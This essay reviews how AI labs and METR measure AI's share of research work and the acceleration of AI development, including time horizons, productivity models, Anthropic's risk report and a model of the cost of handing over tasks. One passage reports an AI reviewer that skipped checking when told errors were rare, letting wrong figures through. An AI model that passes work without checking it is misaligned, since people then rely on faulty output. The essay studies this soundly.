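By August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Running time is a poor measure of autonomy, since a person may have redirected the agent every few minutes. OpenAI therefore also looked at individual tasks, using an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

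Success rates generally rose between January and July. But a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group, so those successes were assisted. For example, if agents succeeded on 60% of all tasks in the group, they completed fewer than 30% of all tasks in the group alone. OpenAI announced in the same post that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with frequent interventions, because OpenAI defines the intern as working "under human direction".

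On 18 November OpenAI published a second post titled *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", a common phrase for AI's uneven abilities. Its best-known figure, reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), is that agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes these tasks as finished without human help, so 46% is the closest figure OpenAI has given to a rate of autonomous completion. The average covers very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model. A company could leave overnight monitoring to these agents and still need people for its inference code.

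OpenAI's September data show a similar division. The company sorted the text its agents produced by type of research work. Every type had grown since January, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the text. Measuring by text somewhat understates planning, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the project's code takes thousands of lines. Agents also seem to have replaced some of the help colleagues gave each other. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

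Google's measure is stricter. Google DeepMind reported in its October 2026 *Model cards* entry for Gemini 4 Argon that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of Google's production code. AI completed only about 12% of the changes alone. The exact share depends on whether steering includes cases where a developer only reads and approves a change.

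Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a much higher figure for a different unit, the Claude Code session. On the most open-ended tasks from Anthropic staff, where even the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude was also the judge, and counted a session as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user asked "without requiring corrections". This definition comes close to autonomous completion, but the judge again sees only the session, and a session can count as a success even if the user helped by answering the agent's questions.

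In September, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported a broader measure, the share of work that Claude leads. Leading falls short of working alone, since on Feng and colleagues' scale of user roles an agent already leads at level 3, where the user still gives advice. The forecaster Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also treats leading and full automation as separate stages. Extrapolating from Anthropic's data, he expects Claude to lead internal research by mid-2027 and perhaps to come near full automation by the end of that year.

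| Company and date | Figure | What it counts | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | More than half of successful 4–8 hour tasks | At least one human intervention | An AI classifier |
| OpenAI, November | 46% of 2–4 hour research tasks | The agent finished the task | OpenAI |
| Google, October | About 88% of code changes | A human steered or contributed | Google |
| Anthropic, May | 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks | Clear success with no corrections needed | Claude |
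| Anthropic, September | 26% of AI research and development | Claude "leads" the work | Anthropic |

Readers can't use this table to rank the three companies' agents, because its figures cover different amounts of work. A session may contain one small request or a day's work, and a research task may need twenty code changes, any of which could need help. If each change independently had a 95% chance of needing no help, a task with twenty changes would have only a 36% chance of needing none.

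### Research towards a goal that people set

Anthropic also tests how well Claude does research when people supply the goal. In one test, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible while still passing checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The result resembles Claude Opus 4.6's unusually high scores on METR's optimisation tasks.

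A second experiment covered more of the research process. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000.

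People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the method did not transfer cleanly to the larger models that Anthropic deploys. The agents also worked far more hours than the two researchers, though they cost only about $22 an hour, so this may not matter much to a company. The experiment is good evidence that by April 2026 agents could run a whole project alone when they had a score to measure their progress, which most research projects lack.

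Anthropic tried to measure judgement more directly. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. Anthropic deliberately picked only moments when the researcher chose badly, so these rates do not show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The rise between the two models is more informative, and with 129 cases it is probably more than chance.

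### Internal horizons and projected ones

The internal figures look small next to the time horizons that METR derives from benchmarks. METR's suite can't measure the newest models, so the writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the internal figures with horizons projected from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, were 111 and 114 times as long.

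The hours can be calculated from a second comparison in the same article. The projection for the frontier of AI on 1 September was 26.7 hours, which Naam gives as 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons must therefore be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the smaller ratios use the same internal figures, the projections for the companies' own models were about 6.6 and 6.2 hours. The smaller ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, are fairer because they compare each company's records with the models its staff used. Comparing those records with the best models anywhere makes the gap about four times as wide.

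A horizon of 12 minutes is consistent with OpenAI's 46% success on tasks of two to four hours, because one logistic curve fits both. A curve that passes through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at three hours crosses 50% at a little over two hours, and has nearly the same slope as METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6.

METR's measurements of Opus 4.6 allow a comparison without projection. The model's horizons were about 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%, both between five and six times OpenAI's internal figures, even though Opus 4.6 was probably weaker than the models OpenAI's researchers had by the autumn. So benchmark tasks seem to give much longer horizons than real research tasks. How much of the remaining gap is real depends on the projections, which extend well beyond anything METR has measured. If the ratio between the two horizons stayed the same as for Opus 4.6, a horizon of 6.6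 hours at 80% success would correspond to nearly 70 hours at 50%, but the longest task in METR's suite takes about 30 hours.

Naam answers the objections that the ECI may be the wrong basis, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies that published data, and that some tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks can shorten an 80% horizon much more than a 50% horizon. Suppose 15% of the tasks researchers hand over can't be done by anyone, perhaps because a file is missing. To succeed on 80% overall, an agent must succeed on 94% of the rest. On METR's curve, Opus 4.6 would reach that rate only on tasks of about 7 minutes, a tenth of its normal 80% horizon, while its 50% horizon would fall only from 12 hours to between six and seven. Impossible tasks would therefore make the internal curve much flatter than METR's, but it seems to be about as steep, so they are probably not the main explanation.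 The evidence for this is weak, since it consists of two rounded points that may come from different months.

The human times may explain more, because METR's times come from people new to each task. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, a job that METR would list as four hours might be listed as one hour in OpenAI's data.

Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. This may be the more serious finding, because an error that shortens every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. But OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before. If tasks of a given length also became harder, success rates would rise more slowly than the agents' abilities. Four months is a short period in which to distinguish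 this effect from slower growth in ability.

The comparison gives good reason not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of research job a company can hand over to AI. Naam goes further and concludes that METR's charts are badly misleading about what AI can do now. That is too strong for the measured part of the charts, which describes performance on a stated set of tasks, and Naam credits METR with recognising the difference.

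### From more code to faster research

Anthropic's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Even if the code were as good as before, people would still have to turn it into research.

A simple formula shows how the rest of the job limits the gain. Suppose that coding takes up a share *s* of a researcher's time, AI makes coding *k* times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. A job that used to take one week now takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* weeks, so

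speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If coding takes up half of a one-week job and AI makes the coding 8 times as fast, the job takes 0.5 + 0.0625 = 0.5625 weeks, a speedup of about 1.8. If coding were instant, the speedup would be 2.

Thomas Kwa of METR, who led the paper that introduced time horizons, gets a higher estimate from the same 8-fold figure. Kwa uses a standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which the value of research is code^*s* × other work^(1 − *s*). If code output rises 8-fold while other work stays the same, and *s* is one half, the value rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

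The two answers differ because the first describes doing the old mix of work faster, while Kwa allows for researchers changing the mix. METR's example of the engineer who writes documents and pull requests had the same structure. In this case, researchers do the old mix 1.8 times as fast. The new mix, with 8 times the code and the same amount of everything else, would have taken 4.5 times as long without AI. Kwa's 2.8 lies between these two figures. Researchers must have changed the mix, because if each unit of research needed a fixed amount of code, total code could at most have doubled.

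| Share of time spent coding | Old mix, coding 4.4 times as fast | Old mix, coding 8 times as fast | Old mix, instant coding | Kwa's model, 8 times the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

The result depends most on the share of time spent coding, and Kwa's 50% is only the rough median of what people considered reasonable when asked. It hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other research work. If code is a poor substitute, people would have written 8 times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, at least 23 times as fast in one of Kwa's cases, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, people would have moved most of their time into coding, so a smaller speedup would explain the same output. The result stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range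 of assumptions, but falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up routine code much more than high-stakes code.

Other assumptions could bring the gain below 2:

- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers with AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. At Kwa's central value of 1.8, the 8-fold increase is really a 4.4-fold one, and the gain falls to roughly 1.8 to 2.1.
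- Much of the new code may be for "Cadillac tasks", such as a tool that draws a project's dependencies.
- Researchers may write code because it has become fun or convenient, which breaks the model's assumption that they divide their time sensibly.

Checking the agents' code could also lower it. If that adds half a day to a five-day week, the first formula gives 1.5 instead of 1.8. But AI may also speed up work other than coding. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's 2.8 would rise to 3.2.

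Kwa settles on an estimate of about 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree. The estimate seems like a reasonable conversion of the 8-fold figure, but it is open to all the same doubts about counting lines. Anthropic could resolve several of those doubts with data it already has.

Experiments need computing power, so speeding up researchers speeds up research by a smaller factor. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in which the pace of research equals researchers' speed^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If computing power stays fixed, researchers who work 2.5 times as fast make research go about 1.7 times as fast. They would need to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of research.

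OpenAI's data suggest that something does limit research between writing code and running experiments. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user points out that code per contributor at OpenAI also rose about 8-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. In September, OpenAI had reported a record number of experiments per person for August, but cautioned that its computing power had grown too. If computing power limits the number of experiments, a flat count doesn't rule out progress, because agents might help researchers choose better ones. A commenter on Kwa's post had the opposite experience with products. Their team could test more ideas faster but found good ones about as often as before.

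### What staff estimate

Anthropic has also asked its staff how much AI helps. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research and development, based partly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the questions were poorly framed, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

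With so few respondents, even a unanimous answer would prove little about what all staff think. If 17% of staff thought a model could do a certain job, there would still be a 5% chance that 16 randomly chosen employees would all say it could not.

METR also objected that the argument dealt with full automation and missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before that point. It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, mainly because its own tests and the lack of public reports of automated research suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

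In March, Anthropic ran a larger poll of 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the low-value extra work that inflates such answers. It still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a reply from Redwood Research, argues that such a gain would "radically shorten" its author's timelines. Under Greenblatt's formula, researchers who worked 4 times as fast would make AI progress about 2.1 times as fast with no extra computing power. Yet in April, Anthropic described the effect of AI on its overall progress as "well short of" a doubling. Either the fourfold figure is too high, or it measures something other than researchers'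 speed, or the formula gives researchers' speed too much weight. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to state its own view using a precise definition and suggested that an outside group survey the staff. A precise definition would help a good deal, since technical workers in METR's survey gave higher estimates for speed than for value.

### Whether AI progress itself has sped up

Researchers can look at how fast the models improve instead of adding up the effects on each step. *Research acceleration* is the factor by which AI raises the pace of AI development compared with an earlier period. The most thorough attempt to estimate it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

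A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team used about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

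The central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

This ratio includes every cause of faster progress. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, and thinks that other factors played a part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This matches the figure that Kwa's estimate and Greenblatt's formula give for the second quarter,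 but the ranges are so wide that the match may be luck.

METR's conclusion is also narrower than some headlines. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities *on well-specified tasks* at around twice the old rate, and would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. In METR's own November tests, models were weaker on tasks that need judgement, a weakness that a benchmark index would largely miss. A doubled pace also does not show how much agents do alone, because Anthropic could double its pace with agents that need constant steering, provided that they save their users enough time.

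#### Reading the trend

The estimate depends on which models are in the chart. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Mowshowitz notes, however, that including unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, he says, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued as before. A single jump, perhaps from training a larger model, would make a fitted line steeper without meaning that progress will stay faster. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user redrew the chart with such a jump, leaving out the smaller Sonnet models. The data fitted well if the line was also 1.63 times as steep after Mythos as before.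 This was an informal exercise on few data points, but it suggests that some of the 1.9 may be a one-off gain and that some acceleration would remain without it.

Outsiders cannot check METR's broader judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and describe what was missing. It says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

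Anthropic's risk report shows how much wording can matter. The public version, from August, described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

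The result surprised some well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz also cites an Anthropic estimate of at least 1.5 from six weeks before METR's report. Grendel1209 still doubts that AI is the cause, arguing that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so OpenAI should show a similar acceleration, yet its experiments per researcher have barely increased. The objection is fair, but the number of experiments is a less direct measure of progress than the quality of the resulting models.

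Google DeepMind's evidence seemed to point the other way. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress by October. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google credited this to more computing power and organisational investment. If Google's pace did stay steady, that could help explain why METR's ratio fell when it included other developers' models.

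By the end of November, one of the lab's leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had given a different account. In an interview reported by The News International (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The lab released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, so its pace may have changed after the October report. The two statements may also describe different things, since AI could contribute a great deal to each new model without changing the overall trend if progress by older methods has become harder. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement that could settle the matter, so the October figures remain the better evidence about Google, but only for the period they cover.

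## Why the measures disagree

The same agents can pass long benchmark tasks, need help on most real tasks and still double their users' speed. Researchers got these results with different tasks, people and standards. Eight such differences account for most of the disagreement, and each shifts results in a fairly predictable direction.

### Eight differences and their directions

| Difference | How studies vary | Which way it pushes the result |
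|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Benchmarks use self-contained tasks that a program can score; users bring tasks that suit AI; trial participants hold such tasks back | Raises benchmark scores and success in usage records; lowers uplift in trials |
| Prior context | Benchmarks time people who are new to a task; many trials recruit people who know the work well | Lengthens time horizons; lowers uplift |
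| Clarity of instructions | Test designers write out what the AI needs to know; workers have to do this themselves | Raises scores for AI alone; lowers uplift |
| Success standard | Automatic tests are usually looser than an expert's or employer's judgement | A looser standard raises success |
| Required reliability | Horizons use 50% or 80% success; some work needs far more | A higher requirement shortens the horizon |
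| Cost of checking | Benchmarks leave it out; trials include at least part of it | Lowers uplift and leaves scores for AI alone unchanged |
| Human correction | Benchmarks forbid it; usage records are full of it | Raises success but lowers the share of work AI does alone |
| Who is observed | Platforms attract keen users; trials lose people who refuse to work without AI | Raises figures from usage records; lowers uplift in trials |

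Prior knowledge of a project may be the most important difference for software. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix issues. METR's scale uses newcomers' times, so a fix that takes a maintainer one hour could count as a 5-to-18-hour task. A difference this large could explain much of the gap Naam found between benchmark and internal horizons.

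The reliability required matters about as much. *Where's my ten minute AGI* argues that requiring greater reliability shrinks a one-hour time horizon more than tenfold. According to METR (2026), some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are costly and hard to spot.

The choice of tasks can raise or lower a benchmark score. METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, which by itself would make models look weak. But training models on automatically graded work makes them look stronger. Results also vary by field. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software.

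In *GDPval*, OpenAI's comparison of AI with professionals, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of clear instructions. They shortened the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. At work, somebody would have to supply that context, and only a study that times people would record how long that took.

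These factors overlap, so multiplying them together would exaggerate the total. For example, a task with vague instructions often needs prior context and has no automatic test.

### A model of handing over a task

A simple model shows how the cost of checking can turn a time saving into a loss. Let *T* be the time a person needs to do a task by hand, *b* the time to brief the AI, *v* the time to check its result, and *p* the chance that the result is good enough. The person always spends *b* and *v*, and has to do the whole task by hand if the AI fails, so

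expected time = b + v + (1 − p)T

Handing the task over saves time only if this is less than *T*, which means that

p > (b + v) / T

Under the model's assumptions, checking catches every failure, and the person then starts over with no benefit from the failed attempt. The model counts the person's time but not the AI's running time.

Suppose a task takes two hours by hand and ten minutes to brief.

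| Chance of success | Time to check | Break-even chance | Expected time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 minutes | 29% | 95 minutes | 21% less |
| 50% | 60 minutes | 58% | 130 minutes | 8% more |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 29% | 59 minutes | 51% less |

The AI performs equally well alone in the first two rows, so benchmark scores would not distinguish them, but it saves time in one and wastes it in the other. Checking also limits how much a better AI can help. If checking takes 25 minutes, even an AI that never failed would leave the person with 35 minutes of work, a speedup of 3.4 times.

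Patwardhan and colleagues published the same kind of formula, but with the AI's running time in place of the briefing. On average, an expert took 404 minutes to do a GDPval task by hand and 109 minutes to review the AI's result, so the AI has to succeed about 27% of the time to break even. They counted a result as a success if graders preferred it to the expert's own.

| Model | Success rate | Speedup, AI's running time only | Speedup after review and redoing failures |
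|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

GPT-5's 90-fold speed advantage thus shrinks to 12%. This figure depends heavily on what counts as success, because an expert could have used many of the results that graders ranked second. Other experts rated only about 29% of a sample of GPT-5's losing results as bad or catastrophic. If that share applies to everything that did not win, and all the winning results were usable, about 18% of GPT-5's work was unusable. The same formula then gives a speedup of about 2.2 times. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that even if every result were usable, reviewing them all would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times.

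The hand-over model also explains why METR warns that people can't necessarily delegate every task shorter than an AI's 50% horizon. Suppose an AI has a one-hour horizon, its success rate falls with task length as gradually as Claude Opus 4.6's did, briefing it takes ten minutes, and checking its work takes a fifth as long as doing the task by hand.

| Time by hand | Chance of success | Break-even chance | Change in time |
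|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 69% | 87% | 17% more |
| 2 hours | 40% | 28% | 12% less |
| 8 hours | 23% | 22% | Almost none |

Using the AI here wastes time on a task well within its horizon, because briefing it takes nearly as long as doing the work, but saves time on a task twice as long as its horizon, even though it fails more often than it succeeds.

### The slowdown and the one-hour horizon

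In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, yet experienced developers who could use it and similar tools took 19% longer on tasks averaging two hours. These results are compatible. If developers spend 10 minutes briefing the AI on a two-hour task and 25 minutes checking its work, then do the task themselves when the work isn't good enough, a 19% slowdown implies that the work was good enough only 10% of the time. The developers had expected to save 24% of their time, which implies a success rate of 53%.

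That gap resembles the difference between two standards of success, passing automatic tests and being ready to merge. When METR ran an agent on issues from the same trial, it passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 solutions METR's staff read was ready to merge. Even if 10% of the agent's solutions were ready to merge, a sample of 15 would contain none about one time in five. A developer could therefore reasonably have expected the AI's code to work and save time, then lost time bringing it up to the project's full standard. METR suggested that this difference contributed to the gap between the horizon and the slowdown.

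From the screen recordings, Becker and colleagues found that developers with AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. If a task that takes 100 minutes by hand takes 119 with AI, these two activities take up roughly 15 of the 119 minutes, not including time spent writing prompts.

The developers' experience made it harder for AI to help. Someone new to the project might need ten hours for an issue that takes a maintainer two. If both spent the same 35 minutes briefing the AI and checking its work, the newcomer would break even at a success rate of only 6%, compared with 29% for the maintainer. At 10%, the AI would save the newcomer time but slow the maintainer down. The newcomer would probably need longer to check the result, though, which would reduce the advantage. In *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, a talk about the trial, Becker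 (2025) adds that an expert may already know the solution, so that explaining it to an AI takes longer than typing it.

None of this explains why developers kept using AI when they could have worked without it. Becker and colleagues list overoptimism about AI as a likely cause of the slowdown, which fits the developers' mistaken belief that AI had saved them time.

Under this model, a one-hour horizon and a slowdown can both be correct, but the slowdown may not have happened this way. The briefing and checking times are assumptions, and developers often worked with the AI in small steps instead of handing over whole issues.

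### What the model leaves out

#### Partial reuse of failed work

A developer can often repair a faulty solution. None of the 15 solutions was ready to merge, but METR estimated that repairs would take 42 minutes on average, compared with about 78 minutes to resolve a typical issue from scratch. By these estimates, handing an issue to the AI would save time if briefing it and checking its work took less than about 36 minutes.

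This fits poorly with the explanation of the slowdown, because it suggests that developers should have gained from AI in many cases. But METR's staff had the finished human solutions to compare with. Developers don't, and must first find out what is wrong, so the real repairs may well have taken longer.

Using part of the AI's work can also slow a person down. Becker describes a job with two parts, where the AI can do the first part faster than a person but can't do the second. If the second part requires knowing how the first was done, the person may spend more time reconstructing the first part than the AI saved.

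#### Missed errors

Checking doesn't catch every failure, and people can save time by checking less. In the two-hour example with a 50% success rate, suppose a five-minute skim catches only 40% of failures. The person spends an average of 39 minutes on the task, an apparent saving of 68%, but delivers faulty work 30% of the time. If each fault later takes up more than four and a half hours of somebody's time, doing the work by hand would have been better, assuming work done by hand has no faults. The skim is worse than the careful 25-minute check once a fault takes up more than about three hours.

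This break-even point, which Lijo proposes as a standard measure, can be low in practice. Lijo applies it to a study in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. The AI was worth using only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes, which is unlikely for advice that a client acts on.

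Trusting an AI too much produces the same pattern of faster and worse work. Lijo had an AI model check financial briefs drafted by another AI, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer had the true rate, no wrong figures got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The experiment tested only one AI reviewer, so it is weak evidence about people.

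Becker suggests that developers might need an AI to be right 95 to 99% of the time before they accept its work with little checking. If so, uplift could rise abruptly while the AI's unaided ability improves smoothly. In the two-hour example, raising success from 80% to 97% and cutting the check from 25 minutes to two would reduce the expected time from 59 minutes to about 16. Most of the saving would come from less checking, and it would be real only if the AI were reliable enough to justify checking less.

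#### Changed choice of tasks

People don't have to hand over every task. Suppose half of a developer's two-hour tasks have a 90% chance of success with AI and the other half have a 10% chance, and checking takes an hour. If the developer hands over all of them, the AI succeeds at 50% on average and the work takes 8% longer than it would without AI. If the developer hands over only the promising ones, those take an average of 82 minutes each and the rest take 120, which saves 16% overall. The AI is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from knowing which tasks to give it.

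AI can also change what people produce. Some developers in the late-2025 trial told METR that they chose different kinds of tasks when they had agents, or that their code quality, documentation or tests differed when they used AI. The model leaves out such changes because it uses a fixed list of tasks and one standard.

#### Parallel agents and repeated attempts

The model leaves out the AI's running time, which is realistic only if the person has something else to do meanwhile. Someone who waits 20 minutes for an agent loses most of the 25 minutes saved in the first case of the two-hour example. A person can avoid the wait by running several agents at once. They then have to remember what each agent is doing and still have to check all the results, so parallel agents help most when checking is quick.

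Repeated attempts have a similar limit, because the person has to review each one. In Patwardhan and colleagues' calculation, retrying until the AI succeeds raises GPT-5's speedup from 1.12 to 1.39, but it slows a person using GPT-4o from 0.87 times the normal speed to 0.46. The calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. It could underestimate the person's speed if they improve the instructions, and overestimate it if the AI keeps failing the same task, as agents often did in METR's repeated runs.

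### Three readings of the gap

Some critics conclude that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls METR's tasks contrived and argues that they reveal almost nothing about whether AI will transform the economy. No model METR had tested by then passed more than 30% of the messiest half of its tasks, which are less structured and closer to ordinary work. The solutions that passed tests but could not be merged also support this view, as does the work that Epoch AI's graders rejected. Becker and colleagues took the slowdown they measured as some evidence that AI is less capable in real settings than on common benchmarks.

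But the agent's pass rate on issues from the trial was close to what the benchmark horizon would predict, which counts against a strong version of this view. METR's benchmark therefore doesn't seem to have exaggerated the agent's ability to write working code.

A benchmark can also understate ability if its tasks are too easy. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues this about METR's suite, citing a test by Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line program by itself. Epoch presented the result as evidence that AI can do some coding tasks that take people weeks, while METR's estimate for the same model was 12 hours. However, copying an existing program gives an agent an unusually clear goal, so this success may be weak evidence of how AI would do on the messy tasks that worry the critics.

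Others think field studies lag behind AI's ability. Patwardhan and colleagues call usage and adoption figures lagging indicators, noting that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread as firms changed their procedures. People may also need time to learn what to delegate. The late-2025 trial supports this view, since its estimates had moved from a slowdown towards a speedup and probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most.

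A lag can't easily explain the early-2025 slowdown, though. The developers mostly used leading models of the time, which were about as capable as the ones with hour-long horizons. Becker and colleagues found no clear sign that developers got faster over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. But this finding doesn't rule out slow adaptation, because learning to reorganise a whole job around agents could take much longer.

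The two kinds of study may also both be right, because they measure different quantities. The hand-over model supports this, since the same success rate can produce a saving or a loss. The two very different scores that one agent got on the trial's issues support it too. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the argument more generally. Running speed is part of footballing ability, but a player who runs 10% faster is not a 10% better footballer. Similarly, a benchmark can rank AI models fairly reliably without showing how much better one is at the work people care about.

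This third reading explains the early-2025 results best, but anyone free to choose the briefing and checking times can make the model fit almost any result. To test it, researchers would have to measure those times and success by the user's own standard on the same tasks. METR says that converting a horizon into a speedup requires this kind of data, for instance from screen recordings. It also warns that an AI that needs half as many interventions may not halve the human work, because its remaining failures are likely to be more complex.

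The other two readings are each partly right. Benchmarks overstate ability when readers treat a time horizon measured on well-defined tasks as the length of job they can delegate. Field studies understate it when they use old models or miss the tasks that AI does best.

### Which conflicts remain

Some results seem to conflict only because they measure different quantities. GPT-5 can be 90 times as fast as an expert and still save the expert only about a tenth of the working time, because the first figure leaves out the time spent on review and repairs. The size of the slowdown METR found also depends on how it is defined. Lijo reanalysed the data, adjusting for task difficulty, and found that AI added 19% to the time for a typical task but 24% to the total hours.

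Reports of large time savings can also be true even if AI slows people down on average. Participants in the trial did each task only once, either with or without AI, so nobody can know how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that AI may have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

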